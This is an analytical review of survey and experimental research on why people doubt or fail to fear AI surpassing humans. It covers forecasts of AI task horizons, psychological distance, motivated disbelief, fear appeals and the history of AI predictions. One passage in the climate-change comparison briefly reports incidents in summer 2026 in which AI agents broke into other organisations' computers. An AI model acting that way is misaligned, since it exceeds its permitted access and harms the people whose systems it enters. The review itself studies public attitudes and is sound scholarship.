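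When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The institute asked its panellists how long the horizon would be by the end of the year, and when it would reach 8 hours. The second column of the table gives each group's median forecast for the end of 2026, and the last column gives its median year for 8 hours. The third and fourth columns show when the horizon would reach 8 hours if it kept growing as the group's 2026 forecast implies. In the third column, it grows by the same number of hours each month, and in the fourth, by the same percentage.

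| Group | End of 2026 | 8 hours, by adding | 8 hours, by multiplying | 8 hours, group's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3.0 hours | 2029 | 2027 | 2037 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2028 | 2027 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 2027 | 2028 |

The public's forecast for 2026, for example, implies a gain of 1.5 hours in a little over eight months. At that pace, another 5 hours would take about 28 months, until the spring of 2029. But on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results. The model's 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, already longer than the public expected by December.

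The superforecasters seem to have extrapolated linearly, although they may have started from a faster trend and allowed for a slowdown. Exponential growth bias could explain a public forecast of 2029, but the public's forecast was 2037, eight years later than linear extrapolation would give. Some members of the public must have expected progress to slow sharply. Others may have chosen the two numbers separately, without checking whether they were consistent. The experts' forecast of 2030 is also later than linear extrapolation would give, by about two years.

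People can accept a very large increase when they know what it would look like. In the last quarter of 2024, driverless cars provided 0.27% of rideshare trips in the United States. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the public's median forecast for the end of 2030 was 12%. The experts expected 20%. Even the public's figure is a 44-fold increase in six years, or a doubling about every 13 months. By contrast, the public's forecast for the 80% horizon implies a doubling only about every four and a half years. Most people probably did not calculate either growth rate. They could picture a city where one hired car in eight has no driver, but they may have had no picture of an AI that works reliably for eight hours.

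## Does AI risk feel too distant to fear?

Some people expect AI to surpass human intelligence and accept that this might end in disaster, but hardly fear it. One possible reason is psychological distance, which is how far away an event feels in time and space, how unlikely it seems, and how little it seems to affect oneself.

The best-known theory of how distance affects thinking is construal-level theory. In *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance*, Trope and Liberman (2010) measure distance from the self in the here and now. An event can be distant because it will happen later, somewhere else, or to other people, or because it may not happen at all. *Climate Change From a Distance* traces the general idea to the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who thought that people's behaviour depends partly on how near or far things seem to them.

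The theory predicts that people picture an event more abstractly the further away it is in any of these ways. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year beforehand, a guest thinks of well-dressed people and a couple's love for each other. The day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

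Human extinction caused by AI is distant in most of these ways. Many people would place it decades ahead, it would happen to "humanity" rather than to anyone in particular, and nothing like it has ever happened. Someone who thinks about it may therefore have only a general idea, such as "loss of control", with no frightening details. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly list the absence of "self-referential anchors", or links to the listener's own life, among the reasons that warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people.

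This theory treats unlikely events as distant, so it can explain why people who doubt that superintelligence will arrive don't fear it. But it can also explain why some people who do expect superintelligence are calm, if they don't expect it until 2060 or imagine that it will mostly affect others.

### Does distance make people think abstractly?

On this account, distance makes people think abstractly, and abstract thoughts frighten them less. Calderon and colleagues tested the first claim in four experiments with 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions. Each experiment varied one kind of distance. Participants then chose between two descriptions of everyday actions, one about how a person does the action and one about why. For locking a door, the options were putting a key in the lock and securing the house. Choosing the "why" description counted as thinking more abstractly.

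The table's results are in standard deviations, which measure how much individuals differ from one another. An effect of 0.9 is large, and one below 0.1 is hard to detect without thousands of participants. The last column comes from a separate check of how much more distant the "far" version felt than the "near" one.

| Kind of distance | Effect on abstract thinking | Effect in the original study | Effect on felt distance |
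|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Space | 0.04 | 0.55 | 1.22 |
| Likelihood | 0.03 | no single original | 1.98 |
| Social | −0.27 | no single original | 1.58 |

The "far" versions did feel far away, but they hardly made people think more abstractly. In the experiment on time, people chose the abstract description for an average of 9.41 out of 19 actions when the actions were distant and 9.09 when they were close. Social distance seemed to make people think *less* abstractly, but the abstract descriptions sounded more flattering, and people may prefer flattering descriptions of those close to them. The effect disappeared when Calderon and colleagues controlled for how flattering the descriptions were.

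Earlier experiments were far too small to detect effects of this size. Their median sample was 70 people, and it would take about 4,900 to detect the effect of time reliably. A 2015 review combining these experiments found a medium-sized effect. But other researchers later reanalysed the same data, correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and their estimate was close to zero.

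These results don't rule out the theory for catastrophes. The participants, whose average age was 21.6, described ordinary actions. All four experiments measured abstraction with the same questionnaire, and no alternative measure clearly works, because the four others tried had failed a pretest in which people deliberately thought in more abstract or more concrete terms.

YouGov's April 2026 poll also gives some reason to doubt that abstract dangers worry people less. It asked Americans how concerned they were about 15 possible results of AI, showing each person a random ten. Of those asked, 80% were concerned about the abstract danger of "a decline of human oversight in decision-making", while 69% were concerned about AI helping criminals, which is easier to picture.

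### Fear that does not follow probability

Distance could still reduce fear even if it doesn't make people think abstractly. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argues that people respond to a risk both by judging how likely and how bad the outcomes are and by reacting emotionally, with worry, fear or dread. The two influence each other, but the emotion also depends on how soon the danger will come and how vividly the person imagines it, neither of which changes how probable it is.

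People's fear of something can therefore differ from their judgment of how dangerous it is. Many people are afraid of plane crashes while knowing that they are very unlikely, but get into a car without worrying. People with phobias usually know that the situations they fear pose little danger.

Loewenstein and colleagues also distinguish the emotions people feel while thinking about a risk from those they expect to feel if the outcome happens. Sam Harris thought that AI would probably destroy humanity but could not make himself afraid, though he presumably expected to be terrified if it began to happen. On this theory, his lack of fear in advance is not strange, because the danger was neither immediate nor easy to picture.

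However, some of the research that Loewenstein and colleagues review suggests that AI should frighten people. In studies of hazardous technologies, people's sense of risk depended partly on dread, which includes a perceived lack of control and the potential for catastrophe, and partly on how unknown the hazard seemed, which includes how new it was and how long its harm would take to appear. Superintelligence would score highly on all of these. But people in these studies rated hazards because a researcher asked them to, much as they would in a poll. The studies may therefore explain why people express so much concern about AI when a poll names the danger, but they don't show that people feel afraid at other times.

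Between March 2025 and April 2026, the share of Americans who told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end the human race rose from 37% to 45%, while the share who ticked "scared" hardly changed. The margin of error for a change between these two polls is about 5.5 points, so the eight-point rise is probably real. By April 2026, concern about AI in particular was no lower than concern about "a technology" ending the human race, which had stood at 41% a few weeks earlier.

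Over the same period, the share who thought AI had surpassed or would surpass people fell from 60% to 54%. That drop is only just larger than the margin of error, so belief may not have fallen at all, but it almost certainly didn't rise by as much as concern did. If disbelief were the main thing keeping people calm, concern about extinction should not have risen unless belief did too. Some other change, such as growing distrust of AI companies, must have increased it. These are national figures, though, and the people who became concerned could be different from those who became doubtful.

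A story's vividness seems to matter more than whether the danger is real. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study that compared several stories about harm from AI. The most compelling was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was also the only hypothetical one, as the others came from news reports. According to construal-level theory, this should have made the story feel more distant, but the focus on a single victim apparently outweighed this effect.

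A University of Zurich study found that people distinguish clearly between abstract scenarios and specific problems, and take the specific problems particularly seriously. They feared for their jobs more than for human survival. Both risk as feelings and construal-level theory predict this, but it would also happen if people simply thought losing a job was more likely than extinction.

### Society and oneself

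The clearest sign in polls that AI feels distant is that people expect it to affect society more than their own lives. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 61% of Americans said AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% said it would affect their own life a lot. Another 39% expected some effect, 21% a little and 7% none.

This gap isn't a general feeling that AI is remote, because it almost disappears when people think about benefits:

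| Expected effects of AI | On society | On own life |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 31% | 31% |
| Neither positive nor negative | 17% | 28% |
| Negative | 46% | 28% |
| Not sure | 8% | 12% |

People were just as likely to expect AI to benefit them as to benefit society, but much less likely to expect it to harm them than to harm society. They seem to expect other people to suffer most of the harm. If they thought AI would mainly affect other people, they should have expected fewer benefits for themselves too.

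The answers about work follow a similar pattern. Among adults, 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States, while 41% of employed people expected it to do so in their own industry. Among employed people, 36% were concerned about losing their own job or having their hours or salary cut, while 76% of the adults who were asked were concerned about "the replacement of human jobs" in general.

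A gap of this kind can be completely accurate. If AI will eliminate 15% of jobs and every worker knows it, all of them will expect fewer jobs, and most will correctly expect to keep their own. Losses could also be concentrated in a few industries, while most people work in others. About a fifth of YouGov's respondents were retired. Among people aged 65 and over, 65% expected AI to affect society a lot and 14% expected it to affect their own life a lot, which may be a sensible forecast for people who no longer have a job to lose.

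The gap becomes a bias if people's estimates for themselves don't match their estimates for the group. In the example above, workers' chances of losing their jobs must average 15%. If each worker estimated their own chance at 5%, they would be too optimistic as a group, even though nobody could say which individuals were wrong. Detecting this requires a survey that asks for probabilities. YouGov asked about concern instead, and its figures give no sign that workers were too relaxed. Only 2% of respondents said they had lost work or pay because of AI, and 74% said nobody they knew had, so concern about one's own job was far more common than reported losses.

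Extinction leaves much less room for an accurate gap, because an event that kills everyone kills the respondent too. Even if all of the 19% who expected AI to affect their own life a lot were also concerned about extinction, that leaves

45 − 19 = 26

percent of adults who were concerned that AI would end the human race but didn't expect it to affect their own life a lot. Some of them may have thought extinction possible but unlikely, in which case both answers make sense. Others may have expected it after their own death. The rest had probably not connected the two questions, which is what we would expect if extinction felt like something that happens to humanity and not to oneself.

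### Bringing the danger closer

Researchers can test whether distance itself keeps people calm by making a danger seem closer and measuring whether fear increases. No published experiment seems to have done this for human extinction caused by AI, and the closest one is about jobs.

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who had also worked on the GovAI survey, randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The forecast date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group read no forecast. All the participants then said how worried they were about losing their jobs, when they expected automation to happen and which policies they supported.

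The people given 2026 were not the most worried, although they should have been if distance in time reduces worry. According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for policies such as a universal basic income or limits on automation. As a group, people who read any of the three forecasts were more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than people who read none, but their policy preferences were the same.

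UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that 2060 was the only date that significantly increased worry about losing a job. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found this forecast more credible than claims of imminent disruption. If so, moving the date to 2026 brought the event closer in time but made it seem less likely. A warning that superintelligence will arrive in two years could fail for the same reason, especially with people who already expect slow progress.

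If the experiment's groups were equal in size, with about 610 people in each, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between any two of them. It could easily have missed a smaller difference. It also compared different dates for the same abstract forecast, so we can learn little from it about the effect of making a danger more vivid.

*The As-If Machine* (2026) tests a more elaborate approach, a tool that uses generative AI to help people write a personalised simulation of how a distant policy risk might affect them. It reports two experiments, one on science funding and one on the cybersecurity of satellites. Some participants used the tool, others read an expert's description of the risk, and others wrote about an unrelated topic. The table shows how much the tool changed people's answers compared with each alternative, in standard deviations.

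| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Expert's description | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Attitude to policy | Expert's description | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Attitude to policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 | 0.67 |

So how distant the risk feels can change a good deal in a short time. An effect of 0.90 means that, about 74% of the time, a randomly chosen person who used the tool would feel closer to the risk than a randomly chosen person who wrote about something unrelated. The tool worked about as well for people who disliked AI as for people who liked it.

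However, making the risks feel closer did not affect attitudes consistently. Both risks came to feel closer by similar amounts, but attitudes to satellite cybersecurity changed several times as much as attitudes to science funding, where the 0.10 change could have been chance. Perhaps people already had firmer opinions about science funding. The experiments measured closeness and policy attitudes but not fear, so they don't show whether people who felt that AI risk was closer would also fear it more.

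### The comparison with climate change

Researchers asked the same question about climate change long before they asked it about AI. *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006) applied the risk-as-feelings account to global warming, arguing that associations and emotions influence people's sense of risk at least as much as analysis does. Many researchers have since proposed that climate change feels remote to people who haven't experienced its effects, and that this discourages them from acting on it. If they are right, campaigns should talk about local floods and people's own children instead of the fate of polar bears in 2100.

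Studies that measure both distance and fear do find a connection. *The mediating role of social distance* lists research in which people who felt closer to climate change, crime or terrorism were also more afraid of it or more worried about it. But these studies generally measured several kinds of distance together, and one kind is how unlikely a person thinks an event is. Part of the connection may therefore exist only because people worry more about things they consider likely. Fear could also make a danger feel close, in which case making it feel closer wouldn't necessarily make anyone more afraid.

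Attempts to change behaviour by making a problem feel closer have had disappointing results. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a study of hikers affected by wildfires on the Pacific Crest Trail in the western United States, cites several earlier papers and concludes that there is little evidence that this works on its own. Making climate change feel closer can't do much to change the behaviour of people who already feel close to it, and someone who becomes more worried may still need to drive to work.

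These results are about what people do, but the claim about AI is about what they feel. A campaign could frighten people without persuading them to give up their cars. The climate research therefore casts more doubt on the idea that making a threat feel closer leads people to act than on the idea that it frightens them. It also gives no reason to think that people are calm about climate change or AI mainly because the threat feels distant.

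People can also experience climate change in a way that they can't experience superintelligence. A wildfire or a flood brings a predicted danger into somebody's own life, but human extinction has no smaller version that people could live through first. The nearest equivalent may be incidents like those of the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. These made it less hypothetical that AI could act against people's wishes, but most Americans' own computers weren't involved. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives was no higher in September than in March.

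## Do people reject the idea because it is unwelcome?

Someone may be able to picture superintelligence clearly, and believe it would affect their own life if it arrived, but decide that it never will because they can't bear the thought. This is motivated disbelief, which means rejecting a claim because it is unwelcome, not because the evidence is weak. A vivid description might help someone who can't picture a much more capable AI, but it would give someone who dreads the prospect another reason to reject it.

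### Turing's two objections

Turing (1950) described a form of motivated disbelief that he called the "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they cannot. He wrote that people seldom put it so openly, but that it affects most of those who consider the question. They like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and would prefer to think humans are necessarily superior, because then they could never lose that position. He expected the feeling to be especially strong among intellectuals, who value thinking more highly than other people do.

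Turing thought the objection was too insubstantial to be worth refuting. He thought people who felt this way needed consolation, and suggested, apparently as a joke, that they look for it in the transmigration of souls.

Turing did answer the theological objection, that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God gave to humans but not to animals or machines. He linked its popularity to the same wish for superiority, but replied in theological terms. He argued that an omnipotent God could give a soul to an elephant if its brain were good enough, and could do the same for a machine. In his view, building such a machine would usurp God's power no more than having children does. His argument shows that God could give a machine a soul, but leaves open whether God would. *God, souls, and Turing* argues that the objection is much stronger than Turing and most later writers have thought.

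The same 1950 paper also has an explanation for doubt that involves no motive. People have seen thousands of machines, most of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other, and they conclude that all machines are like this. Turing compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is therefore silly. The person who told Rethink Priorities that AI was not close because Siri couldn't transcribe text messages reliably reasoned the same way. We therefore can't infer from doubt alone whether someone is frightened or is generalizing from bad software.

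### Threat to human uniqueness

According to social identity theory, people define the groups they belong to partly by how they differ from other groups. If AI becomes good at something that used to distinguish humans, people might protect their sense that humans are different by deciding that this ability was never very important.

In *The AI Effect* (2023), the psychologists Santoro and Monin tested this idea in experiments with nearly 5,000 participants. In the main experiment, which Simmons (2023) describes in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, about 800 people read an article and then rated how essential each of 20 attributes is to being human. Half of them read about advances in AI and the other half about trees. AI shares ten of the attributes, such as using logic and remembering things, while the other ten, such as feeling love and having a sense of humour, seem distinctively human.

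People who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than people who had read about trees did. They did not rate logic, language or memory as less essential, although Santoro and Monin had predicted they would. The experiment took place in the months before ChatGPT made AI familiar, so the effect might be weaker or stronger today.

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025) reports the result Santoro and Monin had expected. The first of its three experiments divided 240 people into three groups. One group read that robots such as ChatGPT have a remarkable level of agency (the capacity to think and act), another read that robots have little, and the third read nothing. All the participants then rated abilities such as planning and communication on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans).

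| What people read | How much agency robots have (1–7) | Where agency is more essential (1 = robots, 7 = humans) |
|---|---|---|
| Robots have high agency | 5.18 | 4.65 |
| Nothing | 4.41 | 5.01 |
| Robots have low agency | 3.06 | 5.20 |

The scale makes the result hard to interpret. Someone who learns that robots can plan may decide that planning is essential for robots too, and give a lower rating without thinking it any less important for humans. All three groups' average ratings were also above the midpoint of 4, so they still considered agency more essential for humans than for robots.

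A second experiment, with 350 people, measured whether participants felt that robots threatened human distinctiveness. Those who read about capable robots scored 5.10 out of 7, compared with 4.09 for those who read about limited ones, and their higher scores partly accounted for their lower ratings of agency. But the questions were about whether the difference between humans and machines was becoming blurred, and people can agree that it is without minding.

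This experiment also found no change in how essential people considered desires and emotions to being human, whereas Santoro and Monin had found a change only for such attributes. Both sets of studies found that learning about AI can affect what people consider human, but they found different effects.

Other people seem to give up the claim to human uniqueness altogether rather than defend human superiority. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, asked people to rate human abilities before and after seeing a language model's responses. Participants considered agency and feeling less uniquely human afterwards, though they rated their own agency and feeling higher. *AI-induced dehumanization* describes people who judge human employees to be less human after dealing with an AI that seems to have emotions. Capraro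 (2026), in *LLMorphism*, argues that conversations with chatbots could lead people to believe that their own minds work like language models.

Even if the threat is real, these experiments measure what people value about humans, not what they expect AI to do. Someone can decide that love matters more than logic and still expect AI to surpass every human at science. The clearest link to doubt is the belief, common among the Americans Dupont and colleagues surveyed, that AI can't match human intelligence without emotions. If reading about AI makes people value emotions more, more of them may come to share this belief and doubt that AI will ever match human intelligence.

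### Judging the work by its author

Experiments on art and writing come closer to testing whether people refuse to give AI credit. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), Haverals and Martin showed 556 people pairs of passages that told the same story in the same style, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau and the other by GPT-4. Participants chose the passage they thought matched the style better. Without labels, they chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time. This fell to 47.8% with accurate labels and rose to 61.5% when the labels were swapped.

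People were biased against writing they believed came from AI, but they still chose it almost half the time. Some may also have deferred to Queneau's reputation, because the label included his name. Haverals and Martin found the same bias with plainer labels, but they tested those labels only on AI models.

The AI models' results are another reason not to attribute the bias to threatened pride. Thirteen models did the same task, and swapping the labels changed their choices by 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for humans. A threat to human pride presumably doesn't explain the models' bias. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed it from human culture during training. People could also have absorbed it from one another without feeling threatened.

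Better evidence that people feel threatened comes from one of four experiments described in PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable*. People felt less awe at a painting labelled as AI-made than at another painting, although AI had made both. Only people with strong "anthropocentric creativity beliefs" showed this bias. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) explains these beliefs as the conviction that creativity is unique to humans and part of the essence of being human. We would expect people with this conviction to show the bias if AI art threatened them. However, someone who sincerely believes that only humans can be creative would also think less of a machine's painting without feeling threatened by it.

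### When solved problems stop counting

Santoro and Monin took the name "AI effect" from an older observation about computer science. In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck noted that once a machine can do something, people stop regarding that ability as evidence of intelligence. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, for example, critics said that it had used brute force instead of understanding.

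The Turing test may be the best recent example. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reported that a machine had passed it for the first time. According to Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025), the achievement "barely made the news". Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* quotes a friend of the writer who thought most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman.

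People can change their standard for machine intelligence because they have learned something, rather than because they don't want to believe. Before Deep Blue, it was reasonable to think that a machine that could beat the world chess champion would also have to be good at many other things. Deep Blue could only play chess, so people learned that chess was a poor test of general intelligence. They might learn the same about conversation from a chatbot that passes the imitation game but makes elementary mistakes at work. To distinguish learning from evasion, researchers could ask doubters in advance what AI would have to do to change their minds, then check whether they have changed them once AI has done it.

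Turing expected the opposite of the AI effect. He predicted that by the end of the twentieth century, people would use words so differently that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". There is some evidence that use of the word "creative" is changing in this way. *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) presents two analyses of large text collections that suggest people increasingly call AI creative, but it says they are not conclusive and warns that marketing could be driving the change. Most Americans also told YouGov in July 2026 that AI could think at least as well as the average person, so they are not refusing to call it intelligent.

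### Avoiding frightening information

People can also protect themselves from an unwelcome truth by not looking at it. Economists call this the ostrich effect and have mostly studied it among investors. *The ostrich effect* (Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi, 2009) found in Scandinavian and American data that investors checked their portfolios less often when markets were flat or falling. *Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2016) found that logins to investment accounts fell by 9.5% after a market decline. But *The meerkat effect* (Gherzi, Egan and colleagues, 2014) found that British investors looked at their portfolios more often after both gains and losses.

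Investors who don't log in probably still know that the market has fallen, so they are avoiding the news without disbelieving it. Some people at risk of Huntington's disease come closer to disbelief. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting this fatal condition, and a genetic test can show whether they have. In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013), Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey found that few people at risk took the test before they had symptoms. Those who weren't tested were optimistic about their health and made decisions about things like retirement as if they didn't have the disease.

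This is probably the best evidence from outside AI that people can hold a comforting belief about a terrible, incurable danger. But a test result is specific, personal and certain, while reading about AI gives nobody a definite answer. Americans who don't use AI may be avoiding the subject, but they view AI less favorably than heavy users do, so avoidance doesn't seem to have reassured them.

According to terror management theory, people manage their fear of death by holding on to beliefs that make their lives seem meaningful, and they defend these beliefs more strongly when something reminds them that they will die. In a 1989 experiment, Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues asked 22 American judges to set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had first written about their own death set an average of $455, while the others averaged $50.

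The replication record is poor. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), 17 laboratories with about 1,500 participants tried to reproduce another classic result, that thinking about death makes Americans more hostile to an essay criticising the United States. They found no effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised them, although supporters of the theory disputed the analysis. Even if the theory is right, it predicts only that talk of extinction will strengthen people's existing beliefs. For some people, these include the belief that superintelligence is coming, so the theory doesn't predict doubt about superintelligence in particular.

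### Helplessness

People may also dismiss a danger because they think they can do nothing about it. The psychologist Kim Witte developed this idea in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) as the extended parallel process model. In this theory, a person who hears a warning first judges how serious the danger is and whether it could affect them. If it seems trivial, they ignore it. If it seems serious, they consider whether any response would work and whether they could carry it out. People who think they can respond try to control the danger, while those who feel unable to respond try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or ridiculing the person who warned them.

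Warnings about superintelligence seem likely to produce denial, because they describe the worst possible outcome and give most listeners nothing useful to do. Research on frightening warnings, nearly all of it about health, supports only part of this theory. *Appealing to fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined studies with 27,372 participants. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. They worked better when they told people what to do, but the paper identified no circumstances in which they backfired. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) used a much smaller set of stricter experiments and found that threats changed behaviour only when people felt able to respond.

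Both reviews suggest that people who feel helpless will do less about a danger, but neither shows that they stop believing in it. *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011) reports an experiment on climate change that did find a loss of belief. Feinberg and Willer had 97 students read an article about global warming that ended either with disastrous consequences or with possible solutions. Among students who believed strongly that the world is just, those who read the disastrous ending became more sceptical that global warming was happening. The study was small and found the effect only in some students, but the effect closely resembles the one proposed for AI, in which people reject an idea because it is unwelcome.

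People can also doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Campbell and Kay showed people a scientific forecast of rising temperatures. When the proposed remedy was government regulation, 22% of Republicans accepted the forecast, compared with 55% when the remedy relied on the free market. The experiment had fewer than 200 participants. Someone who dislikes regulation might similarly doubt superintelligence because accepting the danger would seem to require strict controls on AI companies.

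Americans who feel helpless about AI don't necessarily deny the danger. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who felt he had no control over AI's future, still worried about his job. Helplessness could also explain why most of the voters in Jain's poll who expected extinction gave AI so little priority. Disbelief couldn't explain this, because they said they expected it to happen.

### Do people resist the news?

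If people reject superintelligence because they dread it, telling them it is coming should have little effect on what they expect. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) includes a pilot study of 331 British adults that allows a rough test of this. One group read that experts think AI is likely to become far more intelligent than the most intelligent human, perhaps soon. The other read that experts think AI could never become smart in the way humans are, at least in the near future.

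| Average rating of AI in the near future | Told AI will surpass humans | Told it won't |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence compared with a human (−3 to +3) | +1.78 | −0.78 |
| Danger (1 to 7) | 5.08 | 4.05 |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 3.80 | 3.26 |

Most people seem to have accepted what they read. Given how widely the answers varied, fewer than one in five of the people told that AI would surpass humans could have rated it below human intelligence. On average, the people told this also rated AI as more dangerous than the other group did, by 0.70 standard deviations. This is some of the best experimental evidence that people who expect more intelligent AI also see more danger in it.

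Some participants may only have repeated what the experts supposedly said, and they might have gone back to their old opinions a week later. Since everyone read one of the two texts, the study also can't show whether one text raised expectations or the other lowered them. And a more intelligent AI did not always seem more dangerous. In a second pilot study, 374 people saw an AI that had apparently found a promising vaccine as much more intelligent than one that had failed, but slightly less dangerous.

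Polls give mixed evidence on whether people doubt that AI will surpass human intelligence because they dislike the idea. In April 2023, women and older people were the most doubtful and were also keener on a pause in AI research, which fits that explanation. But by March 2025 women were hardly more doubtful than men, and Germans who saw more personal risk in AI's development tended to think it slightly more likely that AI would surpass human intelligence.

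Between March 2025 and April 2026, Americans became more concerned about extinction but, if anything, less inclined to think AI would surpass people. Growing fear could have led some of them to reject that idea, but if so, their disbelief did not stop concern from rising overall.

No published experiment seems to have tested this explanation directly. Researchers could test it by giving all participants the same evidence about AI progress, telling half of them that superintelligence would be wonderful and the other half that it would be terrible, and asking everyone how likely it is to arrive. If people reject the idea because it is unwelcome, those told it would be terrible should give a lower probability.

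### Motives for believing

People can also have motives to believe in superintelligence and to be alarmed by it. Stories of an AI catastrophe can be entertaining, as Sam Harris pointed out to his audience. A company that warns its technology could overpower humanity is also telling investors how powerful that technology is, and an organisation that works to reduce AI risk may raise more money from frightened donors. Concern about extinction now divides American liberals from conservatives, so some people may be expressing loyalty to their side. Others may believe in superintelligence because they hope it will cure their diseases.

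Both sides have motives, so each is tempted to explain the other's opinions instead of answering them. The writer C. S. Lewis called this habit "Bulverism" in a 1940s essay. He gave the example of a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has plenty of money in the bank. Lewis pointed out that to find out whether this is wishful thinking, we have to check the man's sums rather than study his psychology. His wishes are relevant only if the sums are wrong, in which case they may explain the mistake.

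A motive can still affect how much we should trust someone's word. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can never surpass humans, and a researcher then announces that it can't. If researchers would say this 80% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, the listener's estimate should rise to

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

If the listener learns that professional pride would make researchers say it 80% of the time *whether or not* it was true, the announcement carries no information, and the estimate should go back to 50%. It should not fall further, because the motive is not evidence for the opposite view. The motive also doesn't affect any argument that the listener can check without trusting the researcher.

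In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro compares people who call language models mere mimics to Thomas Jefferson, who dismissed the poems of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman, as imitation without real creativity. The comparison is a good reason to be suspicious when someone calls impressive work mimicry and offers no test that could prove them wrong. But Jefferson's prejudice doesn't show that everything people have called mimicry involves understanding. Anyone who doubts the critics of AI has to examine what the systems can do, just as Jefferson's doubters could read Wheatley's poems.

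## Is it reasonable to doubt that AI will surpass humans?

Some people who doubt that AI will surpass humans have studied AI for decades, and their reasons don't depend on dread or a weak imagination. The reviewer in The Argument, though, treats disbelief in superintelligence as something to explain, as if people had failed to take in clear evidence. The view that AI won't surpass humans in the next ten years is much easier to defend than the view that it never will.

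### A long record of failed forecasts

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took almost 40. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, observe that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years in the future, no matter when they are made. People who have followed these predictions for decades have good reason to discount the next one.

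More recent predictions have also failed. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* cites Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that when the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, only 22% thought AI had even matched a well-trained human across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

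But these forecasts came from famous enthusiasts, and most researchers were more cautious. Müller and Bostrom describe a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists on when computers would show adult human intelligence. The most common answer was more than 50 years away, which has turned out to be right. Of the 123 people who answered a poll at a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would.

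Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In a tournament that began in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

If researchers always said "in 25 years", the date they predicted would move back by one year every year. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, finds the opposite. It asks when machines will have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says its questions have stayed nearly identical. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the median answers:

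| Survey year | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Over eight years, the predicted date moved 19 years earlier. The researchers may still be wrong, but they are not repeating the old mistake of always predicting the same thing the same number of years away. The record mostly shows that people are bad at predicting when AI will advance, which is a reason to consider a wide range of dates, including early ones.

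### Many kinds of intelligence

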